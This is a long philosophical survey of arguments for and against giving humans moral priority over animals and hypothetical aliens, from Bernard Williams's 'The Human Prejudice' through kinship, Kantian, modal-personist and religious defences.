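Singer is a utilitarian, so he argues that persons deserve special attention because they can suffer in special ways. Williams therefore asks whether utilitarians can make sense of our concern with suffering itself. Many of them use the model of an *ideal observer*, an imagined being that knows everything and favors nobody. The observer takes on all the world's suffering equally, near or far, human or animal. The model is supposed to correct for the way ordinary people's sympathies fade with distance.

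Williams argues that even if the observer could tell which state of the world is best, it would not follow that any of us should try to bring it about. He also objects that the observer sees a great deal of animals hurting other animals, so anyone who followed the observer would seem to have a reason to police nature. Utilitarians reply that we have better uses for our time. Williams finds this a weak excuse, and thinks their real reaction is that the idea is crazy.

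Williams's larger complaint is that nobody who uses the model has seriously imagined being the observer. Feeling every creature's suffering at once, even for a few seconds, would be unendurable. Anyone guided by that experience would destroy the planet if they could, along with any other planet with as much suffering. Williams concludes that our failure to care equally about all suffering is not a bias that needs correcting, because we couldn't exist and stay sane without it. He does think we should extend our sympathies to animals, but he sees this as growing out of human life, as the word "humane" suggests, rather than as a requirement imposed from outside it.

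Singer and Savulescu both answer that this argument works only against negative utilitarianism, the view that we should minimize suffering and give no weight to happiness. Singer has always counted pleasures and satisfactions too. He says only an extreme pessimist would expect an observer who also felt these to want the planet gone.

Grau thinks they have misunderstood Williams, who knew that most utilitarians count happiness and chose the simplest version of the model because he believed his point applied to every version. Grau compares a scene in *The Brothers Karamazov* in which Ivan asks Alyosha whether he would create a world of happy people if doing so required torturing one small child, and Alyosha says no. Similarly, a sane and decent observer who really took on the world's suffering might find that no amount of joy made up for it. Grau admits that refusing to create a world is different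 from destroying an existing one.

Grau may well be right about what Williams meant, but the argument still doesn't refute the principle of equal consideration. A surgeon who felt every patient's pain could not operate, so surgeons have a good reason not to feel it, but this doesn't give us any reason to think that one patient's pain matters less than another's. Similarly, the observer's breakdown shows that feeling everything would be a terrible way to make decisions. In a related point, Savulescu says that Singer manages to exist while trying, imperfectly, to care about all suffering. Grau replies that accepting a duty to care equally is not the same as caring equally. That is true, but someone can follow the principle by weighing interests equally, without feeling all the suffering involved.

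### The aliens arrive

No other animal on Earth can ask humans for a justification or answer back. Williams says the only possible question about animals is how we should treat them. A white man who thought this was the only question about women or people of color would already be prejudiced, because they can speak for themselves. To see what the human prejudice would look like if someone could answer back, Williams imagines that intelligent aliens arrive who live by rules they understand and can communicate with us to some extent.

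A hostile invasion is the easy case. Robert Nozick argued that if we may eat animals less clever than we are, sufficiently clever visitors may eat us. Williams thinks that if the visitors really proposed to eat us, it would be crazy to debate their rights at all. He quotes the nineteenth-century egoist Max Stirner on being attacked by a tiger. Stirner says that both the tiger and the man who strikes it down are in the right, and adds, "I defend against him not my right, but myself."

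Williams also considers a harder case, in which the aliens are friendlier. Their faces seethe with what look like worms, but they turn out to be kind and only want to live with us at rather close quarters. A philosopher might point out that their kindness, unlike their looks, is morally significant. Williams asks what we should say if our disgust never wears off and the aliens peacefully aim to make the world what we would call more disgusting.

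In the next case, the aliens are reasonably good-looking, very benevolent, and much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They have learned that too much self-assertion by a species, or too much cultural independence, leads to instability and destruction, so they plan to painlessly rid us of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Williams wonders whether opponents of speciesism would want us to join the aliens on principle, not merely because resistance was hopeless.

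Humans would probably split into collaborators and resisters. The collaborators would need arguments that they shared with the aliens. Those arguments might not support collaboration, since even principles that every rational being accepts might recommend only a non-aggression pact and living apart. But Williams grants that the collaborators would win the argument if the two species had to live together and the aliens were right that human prejudices cause instability and injustice.

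He then supposes that the aliens are still benevolent, fair-minded and farsighted, but have studied our history and concluded that we can't be reformed. They think things will never improve in this part of the universe until humans are removed. Williams says that people who believe in universal principles might agree, though he doesn't claim that they would have to, or that benevolent aliens would think this. If such people were reluctant to agree, he doesn't see how they could be sure that their reluctance wasn't one more self-serving prejudice. At this point, he says, the only question left is "Which side are you on?"

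### "With a different application"

The resisters organize under the banner "Defend humanity." Williams compares them to a people defending its culture against a group that wants to absorb it. Basque separatists see their cause as ethical, but the ethical concept involved is loyalty to, or identity with, one's own people, not "Basque" itself. For the resisters, it is loyalty to, or identity with, one's species. Williams claims that we already use this concept whenever we put humans first, which is why we don't check individuals for special properties before helping them. He says we never need to spell the concept out because no other creature in our lives could be moved by the same consideration "with a different application."

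This phrase shows that Williams's view is agent-relative. On this view, each agent's own kind has a special claim on that agent, so an alien moved by the same consideration would be moved by loyalty to its own species.

It is harder to say whether Williams means that humans *may* favor humans or that they *should*. He describes people who put humans first as thinking that human beings have a claim on their care, which sounds like more than a permission, and his closing question would be much weaker if either answer were acceptable. But he never argues that a human who joined the aliens out of conviction would be doing wrong.

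Williams's argument gives humans a reason to fight the aliens, but not a reason for the aliens to spare them. Suppose a resister tells the alien commander, "I am defending my own kind." The commander can agree and still attack, just as Stirner's man can grant that the tiger is in the right and still fight it. If the aliens came to seize land for their own people, their loyalty supports them in the same way that the resister's does. If they came because they judged, impartially, that the universe would be better without humans, the resister's loyalty has no bearing on whether that judgment is correct.

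Williams's opening premise also rules out another claim the resister might have wanted to make, that the end of humanity would be terrible in absolute terms. He quotes with approval Nietzsche's story of clever creatures on a distant planet who invented knowledge and then died. Their star went out, and "it was as though nothing had happened." Christine Korsgaard also rejects absolute rankings of importance, but for a different reason.

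The aliens could still have other reasons to leave us alone. They might feel something like the sympathy that humane people feel for animals, or they might accept principles that protect everyone. Williams allows for such reasons, but neither comes from loyalty to humanity. His essay therefore can't be used to show that anyone other than humans ought to protect humans, though this isn't a flaw, since he addressed it to human readers.

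### Is species loyalty like racism?

Williams likens species loyalty to ethnic loyalty, which invites the comparison with racism. In *Why Speciesism is Wrong*, Singer argues that bias toward our own species parallels the biases behind racism and sexism in important respects. Savulescu adds that the difference Williams found between racism and putting humans first is accidental. Racists could simply stop at "he's white," and people who put humans first could offer bad rationalizations, such as that only humans have souls.

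Grau replies that Williams was describing how these attitudes have worked and never said that they had to work that way. In Grau's view, the difference shows that concern for humanity is at least as basic for many of us as anything we might use to justify it. That is a fair reading, but a racist's loyalty to his race could be just as basic to him, so being basic can't by itself make a loyalty acceptable.

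Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016) argue in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement* that partiality is justified only if it rests on an attachment that is valuable in some way. Suppose two strangers are drowning on one side of a pier and your brother is drowning on the other. It seems permissible to save your brother, even though you would normally have to save the two. But if the one person were a stranger of your own race, their race would not excuse saving them instead of the two. A defender of species loyalty therefore has to say what is valuable about belonging to the human species.

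Williams says only that the idea of species loyalty is coherent and that people may argue about its merits. He acknowledges the lies and violence that often go with group loyalties. He also observes that critically minded people tend to oppose such loyalties in dominant groups while accepting them, up to a point, in subordinate ones. He says it is a good question why they do this, but he does not answer it.

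In the stories about aliens, humans are the weaker group and stand to lose their way of life or their existence, while on Earth they are by far the dominant group. This difference matters for Williams's argument, because a reader could side with the resisters and still think that the same loyalty is a poor excuse for what humans do to pigs. Williams partly agrees, because he says that critics of speciesism often have a point about particular policies toward animals, though he thinks their general framework is mistaken.

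### Is "human" an arbitrary category?

Savulescu argues that being human only means having certain chromosomes or being able to interbreed with certain creatures, and that neither matters morally. To show this, he asks us to imagine discovering that half the people around us are made of silicon instead of carbon. We probably wouldn't be very bothered, so species can't be what we care about.

Grau accepts the reaction but rejects the conclusion. He says the relevant idea of a human being is the everyday one, which is older than modern biology and already value-laden, and that we would still regard our silicon neighbors as human in that sense. Grau is probably right that Williams did not have genes in mind. Williams does write that "human being" means an animal belonging to our species, which sounds biological, but he also denies that a fertilized human egg is already such an animal, even though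 it has all the right genes.

This answers the complaint about chromosomes, but race is an everyday concept too, and for centuries people have attached values to it, many of them vile. A concept's age and richness don't show that it deserves moral weight. Grau's everyday concept also has unclear boundaries. If silicon people count as human because of how we would respond to them, aliens who had lived among us long enough might count too, and it would no longer be clear whom the resisters were defending.

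Savulescu also tampers with the burning building. Imagine hearing that the human beings trapped inside are *permanently unconscious*. Few people would now want to send every available fire engine. Pugh and colleagues develop the point with two further cases, each involving a kindly extraterrestrial who is a person in the philosophical sense and is trapped in another room of the building:

- If the only human there is permanently unconscious, they think that a rescuer who can save just one ought to save the extraterrestrial.
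- If the human is a person too, they find it plausible that the rescuer may choose the human.

They infer that the original rescue seemed so urgent mainly because those inside were persons, not because they were human. This counts against Williams's claim that we need to know nothing more about the people inside, but it doesn't show that being human counts for nothing. Grau borrows an example from the philosopher Cora Diamond, who points out that we don't eat our dead. A personist will struggle to explain why we don't, since the dead are no longer persons.

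The second extraterrestrial case is close to what Williams wanted, since the rescuer favors the human simply as one of us. But Pugh and colleagues only tentatively allow a weak partiality based on the history that humans share, and they rank it below the duties owed to all persons. It permits the rescuer to save one human over one alien, but presumably not one human over five aliens.

### Misreadings, and Singer's answer

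Diamond (2018), in *Bernard Williams on the Human Prejudice*, argues that several critics, including Singer and Jeff McMahan, have misunderstood the essay. Diamond reads it alongside the rest of Williams's ethics, including his attacks on moral theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006), Williams thought that our ethical life is too untidy for any systematic theory to capture. If that is the right background, Williams is describing how humans already make sense of what they do and denying that they need permission from a higher authority, rather than proposing a principle about species and failing to prove it. This reading makes the essay harder to refute, but the essay still doesn't answer a reader who doubts that the practice is a good one.

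Singer would answer Williams's question, "Which side are you on?", by saying, "I'm on the side that does what is right." He finds it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge could see no alternative to removing our species. But if removal were the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, he thinks we should overcome our tribal instincts and accept it. According to Grau, Savulescu says self-interest could rationally justify resistance even if resisting were morally wrong. Grau objects that this changes the subject, since Williams was asking whether someone who believes in universal principles could justify resistance *morally*.

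Singer thus accepts as a consequence of such principles what Williams meant as a reason to give up on them. Grau sees a clash of sensibilities that argument may never settle. But believers in universal principles can avoid this consequence in a way that neither Williams nor Singer discusses in this exchange. Williams's argument works best against someone who thinks that only outcomes matter. A resister might instead hold that no agent may kill innocent people of any species to improve the universe. That resister can refuse to collaborate without appealing to loyalty, and can hardly be accused of a self-serving prejudice, because the same principle would forbid humans to exterminate the aliens.

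## Kinship, fellowship and other ties among humans

Williams never said what is valuable about belonging to the human species. Other philosophers also base human priority on a tie among humans, and some describe the tie more fully. They need to, because the man the rescuer saves is a stranger, and being human may be all the two have in common.

### Nozick's lions

In 1983 the philosopher Robert Nozick reviewed *The Case for Animal Rights*, in which Tom Regan argues that many animals have rights. Nozick's review, "About Mammals and People," addresses a standard problem for anyone who ranks humans above animals because of their minds: some humans with severe cognitive disabilities have no greater mental capacities than some animals. Nozick suggests that simply being human may command special respect only from other humans. This would follow from a general principle that members of any species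 "may legitimately" give their own kind more weight than an impartial observer would (quoted in Milburn 2018, *Nozick's Libertarian Critique of Regan*). On this principle, if lions were moral agents, nobody could criticize them for putting other lions first.

This is principle 4, which permits every agent to favor its own kind. It doesn't require humans to favor humans, and an alien could cite it to defend favoring aliens.

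The principle's generality doesn't justify the permission, even though it makes the principle look fair. "Members of any race may give their fellows more weight" is just as general, and few people would accept it. Nozick needs to explain why species is different. In his review, he suggests that we see all humans, including those with severe disabilities, as part of the texture of human history, achievement and family life, and that we see animals against a different background. He says the total difference between these "two rich tapestries" is what matters morally.

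It isn't clear what sort of reason Nozick is giving. If the human tapestry matters because it is rich, an alien historian could appreciate it too, and Nozick is then appealing to a feature of humans rather than a tie among them. If it matters because it is *ours*, that doesn't help explain why humans may favor one another. Nozick worried that scoundrels could also defend themselves by saying that some differences are too complicated to state, and Milburn reports that Nozick admitted his arguments here were weak.

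Nozick denied that this weakness settled much, since hardly anyone had tried to work out a theory of why species matters. Three decades later, as Milburn points out, Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer concluded instead that if nobody has found a convincing reason by now, there probably isn't one. Nozick was a vegetarian and had argued that Americans in general should be too, so he evidently didn't think that putting humans first made it acceptable to eat animals.

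### Wertheimer on our own kind

Roger Wertheimer, another American philosopher, had been working on such a theory since the 1970s. In *Slandering Speciesism*, he defends what he calls the Standard Belief, that all of us owe every human a minimum of moral concern just for being human. This goes further than Nozick's permission because it is a requirement, but it also claims less because it doesn't compare humans with other beings. Wertheimer holds that being human is enough for our full concern, without claiming that it is necessary. He observes that people have always imagined creatures of other species whom they would accept as equals, such as the customers in the *Star Wars* cantina.

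His argument has two steps:

1. Agents who reason about what to do have to generalize their reasons. But a rule such as "do to others as you would have them do to you" is incomplete until it specifies who the others are, so the agent needs some category to which "we" belong.
2. The category that defines us most deeply is our species. It explains our bodies, our minds and our social and sexual lives far better than race does, for example.

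Wertheimer concludes that reason binds us to other humans because their nature is the same as *ours*. This feature is *indexical*, meaning that it depends on who is speaking, as the reference of "here" depends on where the speaker is. He stresses that other humans don't need any special inherent property. An alien who went through the same two steps would be bound to other aliens.

The second step is the doubtful one, because the argument starts from what reasoning requires, so "those who reason" seems at least as natural a category as "humans." That category would include the aliens and exclude some humans. Wertheimer replies that our capacity to reason depends on our biology, not the other way round. That is true, but it doesn't follow that the group that best explains what we are is also the group to whom we owe concern.

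Wertheimer has a good answer to the comparison with racism, at least for the Standard Belief that being human is enough to make someone my moral equal. The strict racial equivalent would be that belonging to my race is enough, which is harmless and becomes vicious only when someone adds that outsiders count for little. But human priority does include a claim about outsiders. The Standard Belief gives the rescuer a reason to help the man but implies nothing about the octopus, so it can't explain why the rescuer should choose the man. Wertheimer defends that further claim separately, by arguing that no other animal on Earth can make promises or press claims on us.

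He would give more to aliens who traded with us and whose adults could make contracts and answer for what they did. We would have to recognize their claims because they would actually be making them. If they also cared about their disabled members as we care about ours, we would owe those members equality as well. Aliens who reasoned in the same way would owe us equality because humans can make claims, but they would not owe us priority.

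### Shared ancestry

Any two living humans share a more recent common ancestor with each other than either shares with any nonhuman animal. People who speak of "the human family" may have this in mind. *Genealogical Relationships Do Not Support Indirect Speciesism* develops this idea into a careful argument and then rejects it.

In this argument, the degree of kinship is the number of generations up to the most recent common ancestor and back down. The count is two for siblings, four for first cousins and sixteen for seventh cousins. By one estimate, the most distantly related people alive are fiftieth cousins, with a count of 102. According to the argument, even kinship this distant gives two people a substantial reason to care about each other, whereas a human's kinship with even the most closely related animal gives a much weaker reason or none. If so, every human has a reason to favor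 every other human over every animal.

Appealing to kinship has two advantages over simply saying that species matters. It covers humans with severe cognitive disabilities, who are as closely related to us as anyone else. It also gets some support from the common belief that we owe more to our relatives, since descent might be part of the reason we do.

Two imaginary cases test whether descent matters by itself. In the first, a seventh cousin you have never met comes to your door. Through no fault of his own he is in financial trouble, and his life will probably get much worse unless you make him a large loan. In the second, another stranger, called Unrelated, is in the same trouble, but scientists built him from nonliving matter. He began life at the stage of a human infant, entered the adoption system by mistake and grew up like anyone else. The scientists have died, and not even Unrelated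 knows where he came from. Do you have more reason to help the cousin?

*Genealogical Relationships* answers no, which seems right. The two men differ only in descent, so being seventh cousins must give people little or no extra reason to help each other. More distant kinship presumably can't give a stronger reason than closer kinship, so fiftieth cousins also have little or no extra reason to help each other, and the argument fails.

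The case of a long-lost brother is harder to dismiss, because many people would feel that they owed him more than they owed Unrelated, even without any shared history. The paper suggests that any extra duty to him comes from a useful social norm rather than from blood. People benefit greatly from having a few others who put them first, but they would gain almost nothing from slight favoritism among thousands of distant cousins. Someone who takes in a lost brother probably isn't thinking about social norms, so this explanation may not capture their motive. But the objection to the ancestry argument doesn't depend on that explanation, because kinship could matter a great deal between brothers and almost not at all between seventh cousins.

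A worse problem is that if kinship counts by degree, we have more reason to help some humans than others, and in practice the favored ones would often be people of our own ethnic group. Few defenders of human priority would welcome that. Jaquet's general objection to defenses of this kind is that a feature can only justify discriminating on the basis of *that feature*. If ancestry matters, it justifies favoring near relatives over distant ones, and the near relatives just happen to be human at present. Unrelated looks and thinks like a human and has human genes, but he shares no ancestor with the rescuer, whereas the octopus does if life on Earth began only once. So if kinship counts by degree, and even very distant kinship counts a little, the rescuer has a reason of kinship to give the dose to the octopus instead of Unrelated.

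None of this counts against loyalty to one's species as such. Unrelated is human by any standard based on genes or interbreeding, so a rescuer loyal to humans could treat him and the cousin alike.

### Projects, relationships and individuals

Simon Keller's *Partiality* (2013) groups explanations of why we may, or should, favor those close to us by the source of the reason in each explanation. One example of such favoring is a woman's visit to a friend in the hospital.

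- On the *projects* view, her reason comes from her own commitments. The friendship is part of what gives her life its shape.
- On the *relationships* view, it comes from the friendship itself, as a valuable bond between the two of them.
- On the *individuals* view, it comes from the value of the friend. The friendship makes it appropriate for her to respond to that value in ways that strangers need not.

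Keller defends the individuals view partly because it fits how good friends think. The woman goes for her friend's sake, not to advance her own projects or maintain the friendship.

The projects view gives little support to human priority. Some people devote themselves to humanity, but a rescuer who had devoted a lifetime to octopuses would have a reason to favor the octopus. Many people also have no project that concerns strangers. The relationships view requires a valuable bond between the rescuer and a man he has never met, but philosophers who hold this view of friendship usually have in mind people who share a history.

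If the individuals view is right, shared humanity makes it appropriate for a human to respond more strongly to the man's value. An alien lacks that tie, so it has no reason to give him extra weight. But the man still has value. Just as a stranger has a reason not to hurt the woman's friend, the alien pilot has a reason, for the islanders' own sake, not to take the deadly low route over their island.

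That is a reason to protect humans, but it doesn't establish human priority, since non-humans on another island may have the same kind of value. The individuals view leaves open what anyone's value consists in. If it consists in being able to suffer, the octopus has it too, and if it consists in something only humans have, the defense no longer rests on a tie.

Wertheimer says that what other humans have is "value-neutral," and that we value being human *because* we identify as human. Kinship alone would therefore give an alien who doesn't identify as human no reason to value our humanity.

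### Helping and harming

McMahan (2005), in *Our Fellow Creatures*, accepts that special ties, such as those of family, in themselves give us reasons. But he thinks our basic reasons not to kill or harm an individual come from that individual's own characteristics, not from how we are related to them. If so, special ties should strengthen our reasons to help far more than our reasons not to harm.

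The philosopher Eric Qi defends species ties but argues for a similar limit. *Special Relations, Special Obligations, and Speciesism* (Qi 2016) argues that a father who can save only one of two drowning children may save his own. But if his child is starving, he may not rob an equally hungry child of her food and leave her to die. And if a man decides to murder his neighbor's wife, choosing her over his own wife does not make the act less wrong.

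This greatly reduces what a relational defense can justify, because most of the disputed things humans do to animals are harms. Humans confine, injure and kill animals on farms and in laboratories, which is more like robbing the hungry child than choosing whom to pull out of the water. A tie among humans might justify giving the man the painkiller, but it wouldn't justify hurting the octopus to make it.

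A defender could reply that ties do affect our reasons not to harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* says that a parent has two reasons not to kill his own child, one that everybody has and one that comes from being the child's parent. Qi disagrees and holds that a man's wife is no better protected against murder by him than his neighbor's wife is. The encyclopedia's view seems more natural, since we are especially appalled by parents who kill their children. But it doesn't help the defender much, because the parent's second reason gives his own child extra protection without taking any away from other children. Similarly, a tie among humans might make it worse for us to kill humans without making it any less bad to kill pigs.

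The defender could also say that animals have weaker protection against harm to begin with. Perhaps they do, but this claim about animals and humans would have to hold for anyone, so the defense no longer rests on the tie among humans.

Qi adds two limits. First, like the parents in Parfit's account, we may not favor those close to us when an outsider has far more at stake. Second, officials may not use public resources to favor their relatives. Qi considers natural habitats a public resource for every species, so it would be wrong to destroy them all for human benefit. This leaves a modest permission, or perhaps a duty, to put humans first when we are giving away what is ours and the interests are comparable. The rescuer meets all these conditions if the painkiller belongs to him.

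The same limit would apply to loyal aliens. If loyalty to one's kind only strengthens reasons to help, an alien may rescue other aliens before humans, but its loyalty doesn't excuse killing humans for their land.

### How much does shared species matter?

McMahan also thinks shared species is itself a weak tie, and he compares it with others. Almost everyone thinks that being someone's parent matters in itself. Hardly anyone thinks it matters that two creatures both belong to the animal kingdom, and most people now consider shared race a pernicious basis for loyalty. Shared species isn't a close personal relationship like parenthood. It also doesn't rest on shared values, as belonging to a culture does, because some humans are too severely impaired to share our values. McMahan concludes that it most resembles shared race, since both are purely biological. In an earlier book, *The Ethics of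 Killing*, he didn't entirely rule out that shared species matters in itself, but said it could have "only minimal moral significance."

Grau (2015) replies in *McMahan on Speciesism and Deprivation* that the relevant sense of "human" isn't purely biological, a point Grau also makes in defending Williams. McMahan had also written that being human, unlike belonging to a nation, doesn't give people a shared identity, because it doesn't set them apart from anything else. Grau points out that people do appeal to their shared humanity, often against nationalists, by saying "But we are all human beings!" Being human seems not to set us apart mainly because we have never met non-humans who could converse with us, and it clearly would if Williams's aliens landed.

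Qi likewise thinks that belonging to the human species involves reason, common values, emotional attachments and social bonds as well as biology. These features make the tie sound much more like friendship or citizenship, but the more of them it requires, the less well it fits the human species, because it excludes some humans and could include friendly aliens.

Grau's answer, for the humans at least, is that an infant who will never speak still belongs to a kind whose members typically do, and that we can reasonably think this matters. Many people do, which explains why we see such a child as deprived in a way that a healthy dog is not. But if belonging to a kind with certain typical features matters, it could matter to an alien as well, and Grau would need to explain why only humans have a reason to respond to it.

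Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu suggest basing a weak partiality on shared history, which avoids some of this trouble. Even a severely impaired human comes from a family that has taken part in human history, and a newly arrived alien does not. Weak partiality seems about right for two people whose histories may never have overlapped. It could break a tie between equal pains, as in the rescuer's case, but it could hardly justify the whole difference between how we treat people and how we treat pigs.

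Loyalty to humans might also be worth encouraging for its effects, whether or not the tie matters in itself. McMahan considers the possibility that it makes us take better care of the most vulnerable humans, but he thinks it also leads us to treat animals' interests as unimportant. Since the animals that suffer far outnumber the impaired humans who benefit, he doubts that the overall effect is good. Grau thinks McMahan misjudges the effects, because a sensible speciesist doesn't approve of most of those harms. But McMahan was asking how loyalty to humans affects people in general, most of whom are less careful than Grau.

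### Can a tie give someone moral status?

A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the reasons that make up moral status are impartial, so every moral agent has them, including an "intelligent Martian". It therefore separates the reason everyone has not to kill a child from the further reason the child's parent has, and counts only the first as part of the child's status. A parent may do something worse by killing their own child than by killing a stranger's, but the two children have the same status.

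T. M. Scanlon seems to give ties a larger role than this. He writes that the mere fact that a being is "of human born" is a strong reason to give it the same status as other humans, and that our relation to severely impaired humans gives us reason to treat them as human. McMahan tests this by imagining Martians who are moral agents. Human ties wouldn't give the Martians any reason to treat severely impaired humans better than animals with similar minds. They might have an indirect reason, because they should respect the people who care about these humans, but visitors have the same sort of reason to be careful with somebody's pet.

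Some philosophers accept roughly this sort of indirect status. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* mentions proposals on which some humans have full status by "courtesy" or by "proxy." Others argue that a parent could reasonably reject any moral agreement that left their child unprotected. These proposals might protect the child very well. But if the Martians should spare the child only because its parents would grieve, they are sparing it for the parents' sake, whereas moral status is supposed to be a reason to spare the child for its own sake.

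Delon (2015), in *Against Moral Intrinsicalism*, thinks that relations can sometimes ground moral status. A Vermeer is precious partly because of its history and rarity, which a perfect copy would lack, and everyone has a reason not to slash it. So a thing's relations to the rest of the world can give reasons to every agent. Delon admits that this doesn't give the painting moral status, since nothing is owed to a painting. But he thinks that some relations, such as vulnerability, do affect what we owe to creatures that can be harmed.

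This is a good objection to the general claim, but it doesn't show that Scanlon's argument works. The Vermeer's history gives everyone a reason to respect the painting, whether or not they are related to Vermeer, because it is a fact about the painting. Similarly, an infant's dependence on its mother gives an alien a reason not to take the mother away, even though the alien has no tie to either of them. But a calf may depend on its mother just as much, so this reason may not favor humans. A relational defense of human priority relies instead on a relation between the victim and whoever is acting, and the alien has no such relation to the infant.

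## Defenses on which humans matter more to every moral agent

A tie among humans gives an alien no reason to put us first, because the alien doesn't share the tie. The rescuer's other answer, "He is human, and a human's pain matters more," appeals only to facts about the man. Its defenders disagree about whether his pain matters more because he is human, because he is rational, because he could at least have been rational, or because he has a dignity that comes from God or from human nature.

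Suppose a human and an alien are in equal pain after a crash, and a second alien has one dose of painkiller. A defense of human priority should explain why the second alien has any reason to care about the human, even if the human is a newborn or has a severe cognitive disability. To establish priority, it must also show that the human's pain matters more than the injured alien's. The answer may depend on whether the aliens' minds are roughly equal to ours or as far beyond ours as ours are beyond a dog's.

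### Being human as a reason in itself

The simplest defense is that a human's interests count for more because they are a human's, with no deeper explanation. In every moral view, explanations end at some point, even if ending them here may sound like a refusal to argue. When asked why agony is bad, for example, most people can only describe what it is like.

Shelly Kagan takes this defense seriously without adopting it. In *What's wrong with speciesism?* (2016), he says he long found Singer's charge of speciesism compelling but came to doubt it. Singer had compared speciesism to racism. Kagan replies, in passages quoted in Director's *Speciesism, Prejudice, and Epistemic Peer Disagreement* (2020), that racists rely on claims about intelligence or character that they accept on evidence they would reject on any other subject. A person who finds it intuitive that humans count for more, and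 who also trusts moral intuitions on other matters, isn't doing that.

If this defense is true, it gives defenders of human priority everything they could want. Every moral agent, including an alien, has a reason to care about humans. Newborns and people with severe disabilities matter as much as other humans because they are just as human. An injured alien matters less than an injured human, however clever the alien is.

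This view is also hard to believe when we imagine the aliens vividly. In a lecture described in the Uehiro Centre's *The Moral Significance of Animal Suffering*, Kagan pointed out that nobody thinks Superman matters less because he belongs to another species. He concluded that most of us care whether someone is a person in the philosophical sense, not what species they belong to. Superman's human appearance may make it easier to accept that he matters as much as we do, but the aliens in Arneson's *What, If Anything, Renders All Humans Morally Equal?* (1999) look like green slime. Arneson thinks that if they could reason and govern their own lives, their species would be no excuse for denying them respect.

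A defender could respect the slime and still give the human the dose. But few people seem to share the intuition this requires, since most participants in the experiments with imagined aliens said a rescuer with no kin at stake should flip a coin.

### Rational nature

Immanuel Kant based human dignity on the capacity for autonomy, which the slime could also have. Arneson recounts that Kant had once looked down on uneducated people and credited Rousseau with curing him of it. Kant learned from Rousseau that every human has dignity because every human has this capacity. An autonomous being can choose goals in light of what it thinks good and restrain that choice in light of what it thinks right. According to Kant, an animal acts on instinct, whereas a rational being can ask whether to follow its inclinations. He held that we must treat any being with this capacity as an end in itself and never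 merely as a means.

An alien that can act on moral reasons has the same capacity. The Kantian can therefore tell the alien that the human has whatever makes it wrong to use the alien, which is a reason the alien should recognize. That is a better explanation than "because he's human," but it supports the injured alien's claim just as well as the human's.

It also leaves out newborns and some people with severe disabilities. Arneson doubts that it secures equality even among ordinary adults, because some people reason better than others. Suppose someone claimed that height determines moral status and that everyone over six feet has the same top rank. We would want to know why being seven feet tall doesn't count for more. John Rawls similarly proposed that everyone with at least a minimum capacity for a sense of justice and for a conception of the good counts equally. Arneson objects that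 Rawls never gives a good reason for ignoring differences above the minimum.

A Kantian might reply that a being either has the capacity to set goals or lacks it. Arneson answers with a creature that sets the goal of eating lunch once a decade, three times in its life, and never sets any other goal. It has the capacity, yet it hardly seems to be a person. We are impressed instead by the ability to set sensible goals at a reasonable pace while weighing complicated considerations, and people have this ability to different degrees. Arneson tries several other ways of making all humans equal and calls the results disappointing.

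### Those who could have been persons

Kagan's own proposal, *modal personism*, covers more humans. ("Modal" refers to what could or must be so.) A man whose brain was damaged before birth may never become a person, but he could have been one without the damage. Kagan suggests that this makes the man's interests count for more than those of a dog with similar abilities, which could not have been a person.

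"Could have been" needs some limits, since almost anything might have happened to a dog. Lloyd (2021), in *Moral status, luck, and modal capacities*, explains that on Kagan's fuller theory this possibility comes in degrees, depending on how different the world would have had to be. The man needed only to avoid an accident, while Lloyd's dog Fido would have needed a world where vets routinely give dogs gene therapy for intelligence. What Fido might have been therefore adds almost nothing to his moral status.

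In *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, Kagan says that severely impaired humans matter more than animals with similar minds, because these humans could have been persons, but that they probably matter less than the rest of us. They would then also matter less than an alien who is a person.

The proposal may not give some humans any higher status. McMahan's *On 'Modal Personism'* discusses a human conceived without the genes for a brain that could support personhood. If an individual's genes are essential to its identity, this human could never have been a person. Kagan doubts that genes are essential, but accepts that if they were, this human would have no higher status than a comparable animal. McMahan thinks the proposal excludes many more humans. On his view each of us is essentially a conscious mind, so an infant born without most of its brain, who is never conscious, could not have been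 one of us. He thinks the same is true of most people with severe impairments from birth.

The philosopher David DeGrazia compares a modal person, who could have been a person but is not, to a football kicker who gets no points for a field goal he missed but might have made. Missed possibilities can still matter to us, since we pity people for what they might have had. But pitying a man because an accident kept him from being a person is different from thinking that his headache counts for more than an equal headache in someone who was never going to be a person.

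McMahan adds that if it matters what someone could have been, it should matter at least as much what they could still become. Kagan's original definition left out potential persons, which seems to rank an infant born without most of its brain above a healthy newborn. McMahan finds that impossible to believe. He also objects to including potential persons, and imagines a gene treatment that makes new tissue grow in a dog's brain, turning the dog into a person over several years. If potential persons counted, such dogs would be modal persons, and the view would no longer single out humans. Kagan's later theory does count potential, and he can reply that a dog's potential is remote while no such treatment exists, though the reply would be weaker if someone invented one.

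The proposal also doesn't explain why it matters that someone could have been a person. Kagan himself was not confident of finding an adequate defense, and *Pessimism About Motivating Modal Personism* expresses doubt that anyone can support the claim with more than brute intuition. An alien that lacked the intuition would have no reason to accept the view, and one that did accept it would also have to apply it to brain-damaged aliens.

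### Dignity from God or from human nature

A religious believer can defend human priority without any test of ability. If God has given every human a special dignity, then a newborn has it, and so does someone who will never speak. That dignity also does not depend on who is judging. *The Human Prejudice* rejects the Renaissance picture but grants that if humanity's fate is a special concern of God's, "there is nothing more absolute than that." In Genesis, after the flood, God promises to demand a reckoning for human blood even from animals, and it is hard to see why aliens would be exempt.

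Whether humans also come before the injured alien depends on what God has ordained. Religions have views about persons who aren't human. The King James version of Psalm 8 places man "a little lower than the angels," while in the Qur'an God commands the angels to bow down to Adam. Believing that God loves every human isn't enough to give humans priority, because God may love aliens just as much and may have made them in the divine image too. Priority requires believing that God ranks humans above every other created person.

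A believer who holds the stronger belief should be able to say whether God has a reason for the ranking. If the reason is that humans can think and love, aliens who can do the same seem to qualify. If there is no reason beyond God's choice, the alien may have to spare humans only for God's sake and not for their own, which is not enough for moral status. The believer might answer that God's choice gives humans a worth of their own. This is coherent, but it won't persuade an alien that doesn't already believe in such a God.

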